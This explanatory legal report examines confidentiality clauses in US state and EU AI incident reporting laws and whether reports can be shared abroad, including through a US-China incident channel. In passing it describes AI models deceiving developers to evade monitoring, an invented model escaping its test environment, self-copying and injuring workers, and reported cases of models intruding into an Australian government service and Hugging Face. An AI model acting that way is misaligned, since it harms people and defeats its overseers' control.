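# Confidentiality clauses in AI incident reporting laws and the sharing of reports with foreign governments

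## What is in an AI incident report, and what does a confidentiality clause restrict?

An AI incident report is a document that a law requires an AI developer to file with a public authority after a dangerous event involving one of its models. California's reporting law has applied only since January 2026, those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one of them now postponed. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat incident reporting as a way to collect information about events that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with their own public in mind. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the California Legislature explained that public authorities should learn promptly of emerging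 risks to public safety.

Each of these laws also contains a confidentiality clause, meaning any limit on who may see a report or what the receiving authority may do with it. These clauses matter internationally because one model can do harm in several countries at once, and because governments have begun arranging to warn each other. For example, the United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026. Whether an authority may pass a report to a foreign government depends on what the report contains and which kind of limit applies.

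### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The three state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU duties apply to "providers", the AI Act's term for developers.

| Law | Who receives the report | Ordinary deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
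| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Already applies |
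| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the office that collects incident reports. In New York, a developer that has notified the police must still report to the state office within 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

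More developers have a duty to report than can be fined for failing to do so. Those fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Instead of filing with the state, a developer may choose to comply with a federal reporting rule that the state has designated as equivalent. California might then receive no report, since the federal rule need not require a copy for the state. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the statute's section on incidents, requires the developer to send the state a copy at the same time as it files with the federal government.

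In Europe, the reporting duty already in force covers the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted before any of the state laws, sets no deadline in days for these models. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The provider then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final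 version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The other European duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Under the European Union's *Article 73*, these reports go to national authorities, which must immediately notify the Commission. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The postponement affects incident reporting only indirectly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 73 is in a later chapter,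 but it applies to almost no one until the classification rules take effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that, where a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for supervising the system and receiving its serious incident reports.

### Which events count

California, New York and Illinois use practically the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

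- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test meant to provoke such behavior.

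The conditions attached to these situations exclude many events, including some thefts of model weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's output, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was hurt as a result, the theft would not be a reportable incident under the first item. SB 53 also contains a wider definition, under which damage to property is enough, but that definition is in the chapter on whistleblowers and does not govern the duty to report.

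"Catastrophic risk" has a high threshold too. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) and its counterparts in the other two states require a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. On the most natural reading, an autonomous cyberattack that cost hospitals $300 million and injured nobody would not qualify. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count toward catastrophic risk. Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

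The EU definition has a lower bar for damage, since one death is enough. The AI Act, as quoted in DLA Piper (2025), defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law.

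The European wording also has gaps. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the definition covers harm that has happened but not harm that might have, and that the Act's language about AI systems does not match its rules for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice fills part of the gap by requiring providers to report cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights, within five days, even if no one is injured. The same theft could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. But the code is voluntary. A provider that had not signed it could argue that the theft of weights is not one of the four outcomes, and the AI Office would probably have to answer that theft is serious harm to property.

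### What the developer has to write down

A report in California must contain the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model. New York's reporting form has the same four items. Illinois's form does too, but the sentence in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that binds the developer lists only the first three.

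The required information could fit on half a page. No item requires the name of the model, the number of victims, the country where they were, the cause, or whether the danger has passed, although the description would normally include some of this. The developer may amend its report when it learns more but does not have to. New York's list could grow, because the New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state office consider further requirements, including information from after an incident.

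A full technical investigation would have to reconstruct what the model received as input, what it produced, which safeguards failed and why. The European code comes much closer to that. Its list has nine items, and the initial report must cover seven: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's role, the developer's response, and what the developer recommends the authorities do. The other two are patterns from earlier monitoring, such as near misses, and a root cause analysis describing the inputs, the outputs and any circumvention of safeguards. The Commission published a form built on this list on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). For high-risk systems, Article 73 goes further by requiring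 the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could compromise later inquiries into the cause.

A four-item American report probably contains little that a competitor could use or a foreign government could act on. A complete European report has more detail, which would make it far more useful to a foreign safety agency but also riskier for the developer if released.

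### An invented incident

In an invented case, a developer in San Francisco uses its newest frontier model internally as a programming agent. The model gets out of its test environment, copies itself onto rented servers and, while taking over more machines, disables the software that controls refrigeration at two cold-storage warehouses. Ammonia leaks injure four workers in Fresno, California, and seven in Vancouver, Canada. The developer works out what happened and files an incident report with the Office of Emergency Services in Sacramento.

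The event qualifies because the developer lost control of a model and people suffered bodily injury. Eleven injured workers are too few to meet the threshold of 50. If the ammonia had dispersed harmlessly, the developer might have had nothing to report, unless the model had also deceived the company's monitors. In the report, the developer gives the date, cites loss of control with bodily injury, describes the escape and the leaks in a few sentences, and answers yes to the question about internal use. The report could be accurate without mentioning Vancouver. If copies of the model are still running, the 24-hour duty probably applies as well. If the developer is also subject to the AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models, it may owe the AI Office a fuller account, within five days if it follows the code.

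Canadian officials would want to know what is in the Sacramento file. Four kinds of restriction could prevent them from finding out, and discussions of "confidential" reports often conflate these restrictions.

### Four kinds of restriction

**Public-records exemption.** California law lets anyone request a state agency's records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports. If a Fresno newspaper requests a report, the agency can refuse. A Canadian official who used the same procedure would presumably get the same answer.

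The exemption does not by itself stop the office from sending the report to another government. The same section of SB 53 also allows officials to transmit reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, which would make no sense if the exemption banned sharing. CalMatters (2025), a California news organization, reported that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, while legislators and the governor receive them, perhaps with redactions. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on public access, and the California Legislature cited the danger of disclosure "to the public". New York's statute also implies that exempt reports can be shared, since it extends the exemption to reports that the state office has passed to other governmental entities.

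In each state, the exemption protects only reports submitted to the designated office (in Illinois, also those submitted to the Attorney General). The wording does not cover a 24-hour warning to the Fresno police, so any protection for that warning would have to come from other rules, such as those on police investigations.

**Professional secrecy**, the main European restriction, is a duty on officials not to disclose confidential information obtained in their work. It applies whether the person asking is a journalist or a foreign minister. Information that a provider sends to the AI Office under the Code of Practice falls under Article 78 of the AI Act, which contains the duty and its exceptions.

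The state laws contain a similar but narrower restriction. California's office must limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to personnel with a specific need to know. This requirement follows a provision on the periodic risk summaries that large developers submit, and it most likely applies only to those summaries. Read literally, though, it could also cover an incident report whose fourth answer is yes, as in the invented case, and a cautious state lawyer might read it that way.

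**Recipient list.** A recipient list is the set of bodies to which a statute says the authority may pass a report. An agency needs a legal power to send documents abroad, and an exemption from public-records law doesn't provide one, because it only removes a duty to disclose. The recipient list is the obvious place to look for that power. California and Illinois name state and federal bodies, and New York's wording is looser. For the Canadian request, it is unclear whether a list that omits foreign governments forbids sending them a report or just doesn't address it.

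**Limits on later use.** Some clauses restrict what an authority may do with the contents of a report it holds. From 2027, California's office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary may include only anonymized and aggregated information, and nothing that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Canada could read the summary, but it would learn little about a particular escape, and possibly a year late.

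Limits on use become harder to enforce once a document crosses a border. New York can keep a report exempt from its own records law after the state office passes it to another agency in Albany, but Canadian law governs who may read a copy in Ottawa. An American authority that wanted the contents to stay confidential there would need an arrangement in which the Canadian side agrees to protect them.

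## What would international agreements require governments to tell each other?

Agreements between countries can call for very different amounts of information, and a clause that bars sharing a full incident report with a foreign government may still allow a short warning. In the hypothetical case, where a model built in San Francisco escapes and injures workers in Fresno and Vancouver, American officials could tell Canada about it at three levels of detail.

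A government sending a bare alert would tell another that an AI model is running out of control and has probably hurt people in Vancouver, and whom to call. The alert would not have to name the developer or include technical details. A structured notice would be a form with agreed fields, such as the date, the kind of system, the places affected, the harm and the steps taken so far. The underlying report would be the document the developer filed, along with technical evidence such as logs, inputs and outputs. Canadian engineers would need something like that to check the developer's account or find the same fault in another system.

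An official could write the alert without copying any text from the developer's report, but a notice repeats facts from the report and could identify the company without naming it, because so few companies train frontier models. The notice also requires facts that the official may not have. California's form collects so little information that a state official who was free to share everything might still have to leave half the notice's fields blank.

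### The channel between the United States and China

The most prominent agreement so far requires governments to tell each other the least, and it grew out of trade diplomacy. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would hold talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, held the first talks in New York shortly before the leaders' next summit in September. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻, describes the conversation as part of the existing trade consultations. Bessent wanted protocols for the main AI risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, an account of an interview with CNBC in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

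Late on 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which says the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The fact sheet also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's account is equally short. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the two sides agreed to establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement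 as light on details.

Neither account includes a promise by either government to send the other anything. The accounts also differ on what to call the technology. The White House says both leaders agreed on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese side continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference may be only branding, but it could matter if American officials came to read "SI incident" as covering only the most advanced models. A dangerous failure of an older or smaller model would then be covered by the channel as China describes it, but not as the United States does.

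In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that Bessent expects each government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. If the channel works that way, the US government will have to notify China of serious incidents involving American models, which it can do only if American developers report those incidents to it.

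Bessent described only an alert, and almost everything else about the channel is unsettled. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert and what kind of notification each side would give. Stan reported that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, which may indicate the threshold. The governments have not said who will staff the channel, how quickly a warning must go out or what the recipient should do with it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

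Some Chinese commentators want a much firmer arrangement. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, argues that the mechanism cannot remain a verbal promise and calls for binding terms on which events to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to notify the other. Such terms would be hard to reconcile with the American position. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The same post quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as suggesting that California could try cooperation first while the federal government moves more slowly. The limits in California's law would then matter more.

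Some American analysts expected the two governments to agree on even less than they did. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) for technical experts to exchange testing methods and safety techniques regularly, with neither side bargaining for concessions, and "perhaps" for a commitment to make contact when something extraordinary or urgent happened. They thought the next phase of talks could not deliver the crisis mechanism with agreed red lines that the analyst Paul Triolo had suggested. They pointed to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The September agreement includes the urgent contact they had in mind, but none of the red lines.

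### Did the November talks take place?

The talks planned for November were the obvious occasion to settle the details. Before leaving for China, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on that interview, does not mention the incident channel.

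The two governments do not seem to have held a separate session of the dialogue, at least publicly. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month and reported no outcome. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a session or any decision on triggers, staff or response times. Officials may have discussed the channel privately in Shenzhen. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

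### A fuller design from outside government

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had been researching a similar channel before the governments agreed on one. Karson and Koh previewed that research after the May summit in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and they call their recommendations provisional.

They consider the existing hotlines between Washington and Beijing too slow and too political for AI incidents. A call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after American and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The people on either end would also struggle to explain an AI failure or judge how serious it was.

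Instead of these lines, Karson and Koh propose a voluntary bilateral channel run by civilian agencies. It would carry only technical facts about incidents. Governments would use other channels for accusations about who was responsible, exchanges of intelligence, wider disputes over AI policy and attacks that one side attributes to the other. The proposed channel would cover dangers that both governments have reason to fear, such as loss of control, malfunctions, theft of a model by criminals, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders.

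The State Department could run the American side of the arrangement with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The department already hosts the American end of a similar arrangement for nuclear risks. The Chinese foreign ministry could run China's side with support from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI, or the Cyberspace Administration could take the lead.

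A three-tier framework would determine when the two sides use the channel and how it operates in each case. Karson and Koh base it on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Their wider design includes both urgent notifications and routine exchanges in quiet periods, which would keep the line working and the people who use it acquainted. They prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like a regulatory duty.

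Karson and Koh want the two countries to exchange structured notices, using a shared classification of incidents and a standard template. The template would probably have room for technical detail, but since participation is voluntary, each government could leave out anything it was legally required to withhold or was wary of sharing.

Karson and Koh expect Americans to worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. They answer that neither side would use the channel as leverage if both felt about equally threatened. The record they cite is less encouraging, since China left the defense line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023, when both countries had an interest in avoiding a misunderstanding. Civilian hosts might help, which is partly why Karson and Koh recommend them, but they concede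 that political shocks could disrupt any channel between the two countries.

Karson and Koh also admit that the domestic reporting systems in both countries "remain underdeveloped". A government that doesn't know what is happening in its own laboratories may confuse or mislead the other side. They would start anyway, because a channel takes time to build and the risks are growing quickly. That argument is persuasive for a bare alert, which needs little more than a phone number and someone to answer it, but weaker for a structured notice. If Washington has no reliable way to learn about incidents, Beijing cannot tell whether a lack of notices means that nothing has happened or that Washington doesn't know.

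CAISI's role in the proposal suggests one way around this. CAISI has agreements with major American developers to evaluate their models before release, so a developer could tell it about an incident directly. The state confidentiality clauses would not apply to that information, because the federal government would not have received it through the California or New York governments. But disclosure would be voluntary, and a company might not report an embarrassing incident until a law required it to.

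### Agreements among many countries

A treaty could go further than a voluntary channel. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature. Article 25 requires the parties to exchange "relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

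The duty in Article 25 applies only "as appropriate", which gives the government holding the information considerable discretion. The article sets no deadline or form for sharing and does not specifically mention incident reports. The parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. A state could probably satisfy Article 25 by discussing general trends with its partners, without sharing information about any individual incident.

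The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was not yet in force at the end of 2025. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed, so for now it could not oblige either country to warn anyone. A country that ratified it would also face the question of whether its treaty duty or its domestic confidentiality clause takes precedence.

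The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common format for describing AI incidents in 2025. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* contains 29 criteria, most of them optional, including the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system involved. A shared format would let a Canadian official compare a Japanese incident with a French one without first working out what each country means by "serious". Karson and Koh suggest the framework as one basis for the US-China template. The framework is voluntary, and it does not require governments to send each other reports.

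In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. "Disclosure" could mean that companies publish what went wrong or that governments tell each other in confidence, which would require quite different legal rules. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States has asked it not to govern AI, as Stan reported. If the compact survives, it seems more likely to be a political declaration than to create a binding duty to notify.

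Researchers have proposed binding duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs and create an international agency to monitor smaller ones. Governments would have to notify the agency before any run using between 10^22 and 10^24 computing operations, and include the training code. This reaches the third level of demand, because the agency would receive the technical material itself. The proposal is also far from any existing law, since it would ban training above a hundredth of the threshold at which the American state laws begin to apply. The notices would cover plans rather than accidents, so a government could not meet the duty by sharing incident reports, even if it could share them freely.

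The table places these instruments on the scale from a bare alert to the underlying report.

| Instrument | Legal status | Level of detail | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Agreed in September 2026; no published duty to use it | Bare alert | "Serious" incidents, not yet defined |
| MacCarthy and Schonander's dialogue | Proposed; voluntary | At most a bare alert, beside routine technical exchange | Extraordinary or urgent developments |
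| IAPS channel | Proposed; voluntary | Structured notice | Sudden events that need an urgent, large-scale response |
| OECD framework | Published in 2025; voluntary | Template for a structured notice | AI incidents generally |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on its parties once in force; not in force at the end of 2025 | Left to each government | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
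| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Not yet specified | Risks and incidents |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Proposed; would be binding | Underlying technical material | Planned training runs |

The instruments that governments have agreed on or published provide for an alert, a voluntary form, or whatever information each government thinks appropriate. Only the researchers' draft would require a state to hand over technical evidence. None of these texts is comparable to the binding duty to warn of nuclear accidents that many states accepted after Chernobyl.

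### Incidents that nobody has to report at home

A government can share only what it knows. Developers must report some of the events that these instruments target, but they don't have to report many others.

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. One of their examples is the theft of a frontier model's weights by non-state actors, followed by the uncontrolled global spread of copies. The three state laws generally don't require a report of such a theft until it has hurt someone, which would be too late for a useful warning. Providers that follow the European code would have to report it sooner.

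An AI incident can affect another country without triggering a report at home. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. Australia would surely want to know about such an intrusion, but California's SB 53 probably didn't require a report unless the model had also deceived OpenAI to evade its controls. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the intrusion fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Without a report, California would have had nothing to share with Australia, whatever its confidentiality clause allowed.

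The same may be true of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the September interview, Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for it. A runaway agent that breaks into another company's systems is close to the main concern Bessent wants the US-China talks to address, but the break-in alone would not make the event reportable under the state laws.

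Military systems are another gap. An accident with a military's own AI could easily look like an attack, so it may be the event for which a warning matters most. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the American laws place their duties on private developers. The office that collects incident reports may therefore know nothing about a military model's failure, even if the armed forces know all about it. Karson and Koh's civilian channel could still carry a warning, but only if the military chose to supply the facts.

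Developers must also report some incidents that few foreign governments would need to hear about. If a company lost control of a model and one worker in Fresno broke an arm, the company would have to report the incident to California. Under Karson and Koh's definition, the incident would be too small to share through the channel unless it threatened to spread.

Even where the definitions match, a report may arrive too late for an alert. Bessent speaks of swift warnings, but the ordinary state deadlines range from 72 hours to 15 days. The 24-hour warning is faster, but it can go to a police force that doesn't know an international channel exists. A foreign ministry waiting for the formal report could learn of the incident from the press first.

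Governments can also learn about incidents from the victims, their own cybersecurity agencies or a developer that chooses to tell them. Facts learned in these ways did not come from an incident report, so the confidentiality clauses in the reporting laws would generally not restrict them, although other secrecy rules might.

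## May EU authorities give a report to a country outside the Union?

EU law allows authorities to send a developer's incident report abroad on certain conditions, but not all of them seem to have been met yet. Article 78 of the AI Act contains a sharing power, a provision that expressly lets authorities give confidential information to foreign authorities. One condition is a confidentiality arrangement, in which the foreign authority agrees to protect what it receives. Neither the Commission nor any member state appears to have announced one for AI incidents. A Canadian official who asked Brussels for a report today would probably get a short warning at most, and how much that warning could contain depends on one ambiguous paragraph.

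### Where the report goes first

Reports on the most capable general-purpose models go directly to the AI Office. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, involves national authorities only "as appropriate", so the AI Office may be the only public body in Europe with a copy. If the provider follows the Code of Practice, the file will eventually describe the inputs that got past the model's safeguards, which would be useful to both a foreign safety agency and an attacker.

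A report may mix a company's internal logs with facts that newspapers have already printed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), providers that sign the code must look for incidents in press reports, research papers and public databases, and must let users and other developers tell them about problems. The report also includes any action the provider recommends to the authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Nothing prevents a developer from recommending a warning to Canada and marking the parts of the report it is willing to let Canadians see.

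Reports on high-risk systems go first to the authority of the country where the incident occurred and then to the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider that doesn't know where the incident occurred reports to the authority where the organization using the system does business. Under the Digital Omnibus, reports on AI in very large online platforms, and on most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, go to the AI Office. Under the amendment that the European Union adopted, the AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If an American company's legal representative is in Dublin, the information goes to the Irish authority, even if the system injured people in Spain.

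None of these steps provides for sending a report outside the Union. The draft guidance on Article 73 covers the Commission's role in one placeholder line, "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". It mentions the OECD's reporting framework, with which the Commission wants to align, but gives no instructions on third countries (states outside the Union). Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank that reflects the 2026 Omnibus, still lists the guidance as a draft. The final version could explain how authorities should warn a foreign country, but guidance cannot create a legal power that the Act lacks.

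### What officials must keep secret

Article 78 has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not amend it. It covers both kinds of report because Article 55(3) extends it to everything that providers of general-purpose models hand over, including trade secrets.

The first paragraph of Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the private bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. Outside experts who test models for the Commission must make the same commitment under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The duty covers information obtained while carrying out tasks under the Act, so it doesn't stop a developer from sending its own report to the Canadian government.

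Everyone whom the paragraph binds must handle information in a way that protects five interests in particular:

- trade secrets, intellectual property and other confidential business information;
- the effective implementation of the Act, including inspections and investigations;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The developer's interest is only one of these, so its consent would help but might not be enough. If Spanish police were investigating whoever had let a model loose, the authorities might have to withhold details that the developer was willing to release. Security can also favor disclosure. If copies of a runaway model were attacking European hospitals from Canadian servers, telling Canada would protect public security in the Union. But the paragraph regulates how officials keep information confidential, and a cautious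 lawyer would not read it as authorizing them to send information abroad.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a more general duty of professional secrecy. It forbids EU officials, even after they leave their jobs, to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, especially information about companies, their business relations and their costs. National officials have similar duties under their own countries' laws. These rules do not define which information counts as secret, so the courts have had to decide.

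The leading judgment is *Baumeister*, a 2018 decision of the EU's Court of Justice. Ewald Baumeister, an investor harmed by the German firm Phoenix's fraud, asked the financial supervisor BaFin for documents about the firm, and BaFin refused. The Court held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not public and its disclosure would be likely to harm the person who supplied it, a third party, or the proper functioning of supervision. The authority must judge this when it receives the request. Business secrets that are at least five years old normally lose their protection unless the company shows that they still matter to its commercial position.

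*Baumeister* concerned a directive on investment firms and a request from a private person, so the Court might not apply it to Article 78 without changes. The judgment still gives a workable way to sort the contents of a report. In the invented incident, the ammonia leaks in Fresno and Vancouver become public once the local news covers them. The developer and the AI Office may be the only ones who know that an AI agent caused the leaks, and revealing this would hurt the developer commercially. How the model got out of its test environment would be confidential under almost any interpretation.

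Harm to supervision is harder to assess. The AI Office could argue that developers will put less in their reports if they expect foreign governments to see them, and that it should therefore withhold even fairly harmless facts. This argument is weaker than it would be if reporting were voluntary, since the Act requires reports, but it still has some force because developers have plenty of room to decide how candid to be.

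Under this test, officials could probably send Canada an alert containing only public facts and a telephone number without an exception to professional secrecy. Secrecy becomes an obstacle when the alert has to identify the model or explain what it is doing.

### Limits on collecting and reusing the information

The second paragraph of Article 78 allows authorities to request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their own powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The AI Office therefore could not demand extra logs from a developer just because Canada wanted them. It would also have trouble enforcing deletion in Canada, so a good confidentiality arrangement would need a clause on how long Canadian authorities may keep the data.

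The Omnibus also restricts how the AI Office uses information it collects with its new investigative powers over AI systems. That information may serve "only for the purpose of this Regulation". This limit probably doesn't cover the first incident report, which arrives under a different article, but it does cover what inspectors find afterwards. Even within the EU, under the preamble to the Omnibus, officials may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees. A foreign government that wanted the inspectors' findings to protect its own citizens would have an even weaker claim, unless its help would also reduce a danger in Europe.

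The third paragraph covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Before disclosing it, the holder must consult the authority that supplied it. If a police, border or asylum agency uses the system and disclosure would endanger security, the holder must also consult that agency. The duty to consult the supplying authority is more naturally read as applying in every case, because that authority's interest in the information doesn't depend on who was using the system. But the sentence is clumsy, and it could also be read as requiring consultation only in the police, border and asylum cases.

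Either way, the authority consulted does not have to consent. If France had sent a report to the Commission, it could object to a transfer to Canada, but it could not veto the transfer under this paragraph. If a developer files only with the AI Office, there is no originating national authority to consult. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, is stricter. Its corresponding provision, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 63 Confidentiality*, requires the "prior agreement" of the authority that supplied the information before it can be disclosed.

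### The four conditions of the sharing power

Under the fifth paragraph, the Commission and member states "may" exchange confidential information with foreign authorities, so no foreign government has a right to receive it. The exchange must be necessary and must follow the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements. The recipient must be a regulatory authority of a third country, and a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement must guarantee an adequate level of protection.

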